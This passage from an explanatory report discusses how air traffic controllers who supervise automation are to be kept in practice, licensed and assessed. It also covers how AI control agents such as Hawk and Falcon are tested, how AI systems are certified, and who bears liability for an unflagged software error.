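| No gap over 90 days | Manual skill has had little time to fade | One quiet shift resets the clock, though the supervisor last solved a conflict a year ago |
| Practical assessment in live traffic | The assessor sees the controller at work | The assessor sees mostly the software's work |
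| Instructors with recent experience in the sector | They practise what they teach | They qualify with no recent manual control |

Controllers could log the same American minimum of 16 hours in a month but get very different amounts of practice at solving conflicts. The controller in the training example, who solves 20 conflicts by hand in about six hours at the screen each shift, would solve about 53 in 16 hours. If software handled 95 per cent of them, the controller would solve two or three, and in about 7 per cent of months would solve none.

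The assessment has a similar problem. If a supervisor resolves one conflict in six hours, an assessor who watches for two hours has about a 70 per cent chance of seeing none. Under EASA's guidance, the controller should also know when a dedicated assessment will take place, so the assessment can't test how the controller reacts to a surprise. But assessors may add simulator sessions or oral questions on conditions they can't observe that day, such as snow clearing or low visibility, and a failure of the automation would fit that provision well.

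### What should count as recent practice?

Existing rules offer two precedents. The FAA requires the shift managers who oversee controllers to work traffic themselves for at least eight hours a month, and time spent in charge or instructing doesn't count. In Europe, instructing can count for up to half of the required hours.

An instructor watching a trainee and a supervisor watching software both have to notice mistakes and step in. But trainees make mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert, and good software wouldn't, so giving supervisors even half credit would be generous.

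A better rule would record supervision and manual practice separately. It could require supervisors to work a minimum number of hours with the automation, to stay familiar with it, and to complete an unannounced simulator takeover at least every 90 days. The 90-day interval comes from the present limit on gaps, but nobody knows whether it is right for the skill of taking over manually.

Regulators have already faced a widespread loss of practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICAO gave guidance on extending ratings past the six-month limit, until 31 March 2021 at the latest. It suggested pairing an out-of-practice controller with one who met the requirement, and keeping workload at a suitable level. Limiting traffic would still work for supervisors, but pairing would require the provider to keep some people in regular manual practice. A centre that had automated every sector might have nobody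 suitable.

### A licence tied to the system

Some organisations propose certifying controllers for a traffic system instead of a place. A controller qualified on a system could then work any sector that used it. The system would supply the local procedures, geography and traffic patterns that controllers now have to learn. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) says the proposal is meant to reduce staff shortages and make new controllers easier to train.

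The staffing gain could be considerable. Suppose four groups of sectors each need ten controllers on a shift, and each rostered controller has a 10 per cent chance of being absent. If each controller is qualified for only one group, a provider that rosters 13 per group, or 52 in all, can fill every position on about 87 per cent of shifts. If every controller can work in any group, 47 can fill every position on about 91 per cent of shifts. Training would also be shorter if newcomers had less to memorise.

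IFATCA opposes any licence based "solely" on the equipment or automation, because such a licence wouldn't give enough weight to controllers' skills and knowledge in all possible situations. In 2024 the federation adopted this as provisional policy, and in 2025 two of its committees proposed making it permanent. The committees argue that controllers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they gain through experience and can't easily write down.

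The committees support this with a list of system failures. In August 2024, for example, Brașov airport in Romania suspended flights until the next morning because the remote centre that controls its traffic had lost the video feed. This is good evidence that systems fail, but not that local knowledge would have kept the airport open. De Rooij's experiment supports IFATCA better. The Maastricht controllers who took part knew a local rule about Amsterdam arrivals that the software lacked, and most of the alerts came from that gap. A programmer could add the rule, but somebody has to know the airspace well enough to notice that it is missing.

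Europe kept local qualifications when it introduced remote towers, from which controllers can serve several airports using cameras and screens. Under EASA's guidance, each airport served this way should have its own unit endorsement, so controllers still need to know each airport even when they serve several from one room.

A system-based licence also has to account for software updates. If an update changes when the program hands traffic back, a supervisor's experience with the previous version could mislead them. The provider would have to decide which updates need a short briefing and which need a new assessment, much as it now decides when to provide conversion training.

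A sensible compromise would be to keep the local endorsement and add one for the automation. Europe could probably do this within its present rules. A unit endorsement can already specify a working position, and where an airport uses both a conventional and a remote tower, it should specify which one the controller may work from. A provider could likewise list "automated sector" as a separate position. Under the amended rules, controllers would need an assessment before they received the new endorsement. This would lose much of the staffing gain, because controllers still couldn't move freely between sectors, but it would be consistent with IFATCA's objection to licences based solely on the system.

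### The drone proposal

The FAA's proposed Part 108, which covers drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would take a different approach by defining two jobs. An operations supervisor would oversee the safe operation of all the company's drones, and Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the agency as calling this person the "final authority". A flight coordinator would oversee individual flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise.

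The flight coordinator is closer to the supervisor of an automated sector, since the operations supervisor mostly runs the organisation. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) says the operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, compliance and ensuring that staff are adequately trained. If a coordinator missed a problem because nobody had taught them to recognise it, a named manager would be accountable. Air traffic providers could usefully copy this arrangement, whatever they decide about licences.

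The loose qualifications are harder to justify for airliners, because "expertise" could mean almost anything unless someone tests it.

These definitions come from the proposal and could still change. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents weren't yet public. The review was still under way in early December. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says the FAA reopened comments in January on right of way and on how drones and other aircraft detect each other. Those topics don't include personnel, which is a slight reason to expect the final rule to keep the two jobs.

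### Putting the machine through the controllers' course

If software makes the decisions, someone has to examine the software too. Project Bluebird, the British partnership behind Mallard, created Machine Basic Training by adapting the first course that NATS gives trainee controllers. The human version lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Over 15 workshops, controllers and instructors chose the practical objectives that an AI agent should meet.

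An agent can practise on the training exercises but doesn't see the test exercises in advance. In the test, it controls traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watches and writes a report on each. A certified assessor then reads all three reports and marks each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must get a satisfactory mark in every competency to pass.

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules drawn from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by repeatedly adjusting a set of candidate plans.

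| Agent and test date | Reached the standard in | Fell short in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk improved because the assessors gave reasons. After they criticised it for missing agreed exit levels, its developers gave those levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. Assessors also noted that Hawk had kept the aircraft separated throughout, but they found one unsafe instruction and six cases in which it hadn't ensured separation. The aircraft might have come too close if a pilot had responded late or the wind had changed, and a test that counted only losses of separation would have missed this risk.

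The marking seems fairly dependable. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and they agreed about as closely on the agents as on the trainees. That is good enough to guide developers, but a provider would want closer agreement for a pass or fail decision that could depend on one perceived error.

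Passing would also be weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a trainee. If an agent passed three exercises in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). Three exercises are enough for a human because a trainee who passes still faces months of further training and supervised work with live traffic. A provider could also install the same agent in every sector, so a single flaw could affect all of them at once.

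A software agent can complete thousands of exercises. Instructors can't watch them all, but a program could run them and pick out the doubtful cases for people to mark. The Basic course would still be only a starting point for an agent, as it is for a trainee.

### Certifying software that hasn't broken

Aviation authorities have long certified equipment mainly by looking for parts that could fail. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues explain why this suits AI poorly. One standard technique, the fault tree, is a diagram that traces an accident back to combinations of failures. But an AI system can contribute to an accident while every component is working, for instance by giving a poor answer in a situation unlike its training data. Fault trees also represent people poorly, because people's actions depend on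 what the system has just done.

The paper reports early work from HUCAN, a European project to develop one certification method for all highly automated air traffic systems. The method would assess human performance, training needs, and legal and ethical questions alongside technical reliability. This breadth makes sense because a system's safety depends partly on whether its supervisor can catch errors. At that stage, the project had surveyed existing approaches and set directions for the method but had not yet produced it.

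EASA's AI roadmap calls for trustworthy, human-centred systems that can explain their outputs. EASA has since consulted on detailed specifications that would give this guidance more formal force. A separate industry group is writing a standard for machine-learning products that focuses on models that developers train in advance and then leave unchanged. Fixed models are much easier to certify, because a model that kept learning in service could drift from the version examiners approved.

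Tools that only advise may reach the control room with less scrutiny. *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2025), in which British and Spanish regulators reviewed prototypes from a European project, found no dedicated certification route for tools that only forecast how complex traffic will be. It says certification becomes a higher priority once a tool takes a primary role in safety-critical work. The en-route prototype had no way to detect whether its forecasts were getting worse, and it didn't show how uncertain they were. A provider could install such a tool as advice and gradually come to depend on it, so regulators should look at how people use a tool as well as how its maker describes it.

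### An error with no flag

Suppose a supervisor is overseeing 40 aircraft, and a coding error makes the automation drop AEU666 from its conflict checks. The automation then clears BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level. No flag appears, and the supervisor, who is helping another flight around a storm, doesn't step in. The cockpit collision avoidance systems prevent a crash, but a sudden climb injures several passengers.

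Who is liable depends on the country, because national laws on compensation and prosecution differ. The broad positions in Europe are as follows.

| Party | What it answers for now | How that applies here |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | The controller named as responsible for deciding on conflicts is liable for those decisions | The software made the decision, so it is unclear whether failing to stop it counts |
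| Service provider | It must validate and approve the tool under its safety management system | It accepted software with the error and chose to run 40 aircraft |
| Manufacturer | It can be liable for defects in its product | It wrote the faulty code |

The first two rows follow the SafeTeam Consortium's account of current regulation. The consortium also warns that nobody has formally settled how developers, providers and controllers share accountability when a digital assistant contributes to an incident.

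European product law fills part of that gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured passengers could claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, although they would generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused their injuries. The directive doesn't protect the supervisor from losing their job or being prosecuted.

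Lanzi and colleagues expect responsibility to shift as AI takes over decisions from people. That seems right in principle, but if the rules still name the person at the screen as the decision-maker, that person may remain liable for decisions the AI now makes.

### When blame would be fair

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), human oversight works only if the overseer understands enough to recognise when to act and has enough control to do it. Organisations also have to assign the job explicitly, train people for it, and give them time and resources. Otherwise, oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

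For an air traffic supervisor, this suggests five conditions:

- The screen showed something that an attentive person could have recognised as a problem.
- The supervisor had time to notice it, decide and get an instruction to the pilot.
- They had the authority to overrule the software, and a working radio.
- They had recent practice at taking over in similar traffic.
- A written procedure made it their job to look for this kind of problem.

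Blaming the supervisor in the example would be unfair even if their training had been excellent, because the case fails the first condition and probably the second. The supervisor had a radio and, presumably, the authority to use it, and the radar showed both aircraft, so a prosecutor could say that the danger was plainly visible. But nothing marked this pair out from the rest, and checking all 780 pairs of aircraft once, at ten seconds a pair, would take 130 minutes.

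The case would be different if a clear flag had appeared eight minutes earlier and the supervisor had ignored it to look at their phone, because they would have had a warning, plenty of time and an obvious duty to respond.

Many cases will fall between these two. Investigators could replay the traffic to, say, 20 other licensed supervisors without telling them what went wrong. If 18 of them stepped in, the original supervisor's inaction would need explaining. If only two did, the job was too hard, and replacing the supervisor wouldn't make the next shift safer. Investigators should allow for people being more alert in a simulator than at work.

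Supervisors who can't be blamed for unflagged errors may stop looking for them. A provider can address this by giving them specific checks that they have time to do, such as reviewing every aircraft whose pilot has recently made a radio request. It would then be fair to hold supervisors responsible for skipping those checks. A general duty to notice everything would mostly serve to assign blame after an error.

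Other people are also better able to find silent errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which staff study a system's results over days or weeks and correct its design. A provider's analysts could run each day's recordings through an independent conflict checker. If the automation had dropped other aircraft from its checks in the previous month, the analysts might have found the fault before it affected AEU666. When a provider doesn't do this work, its managers should bear much of the responsibility for a repeated silent error.

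The licence could state these limits. An endorsement for an automated sector could list the highest traffic level at which its holder had shown they could take over, and the kinds of failure tested. If a controller had passed with 20 aircraft and a clear flag, a court could then see that the licence did not certify them to take over 40 aircraft without a flag.
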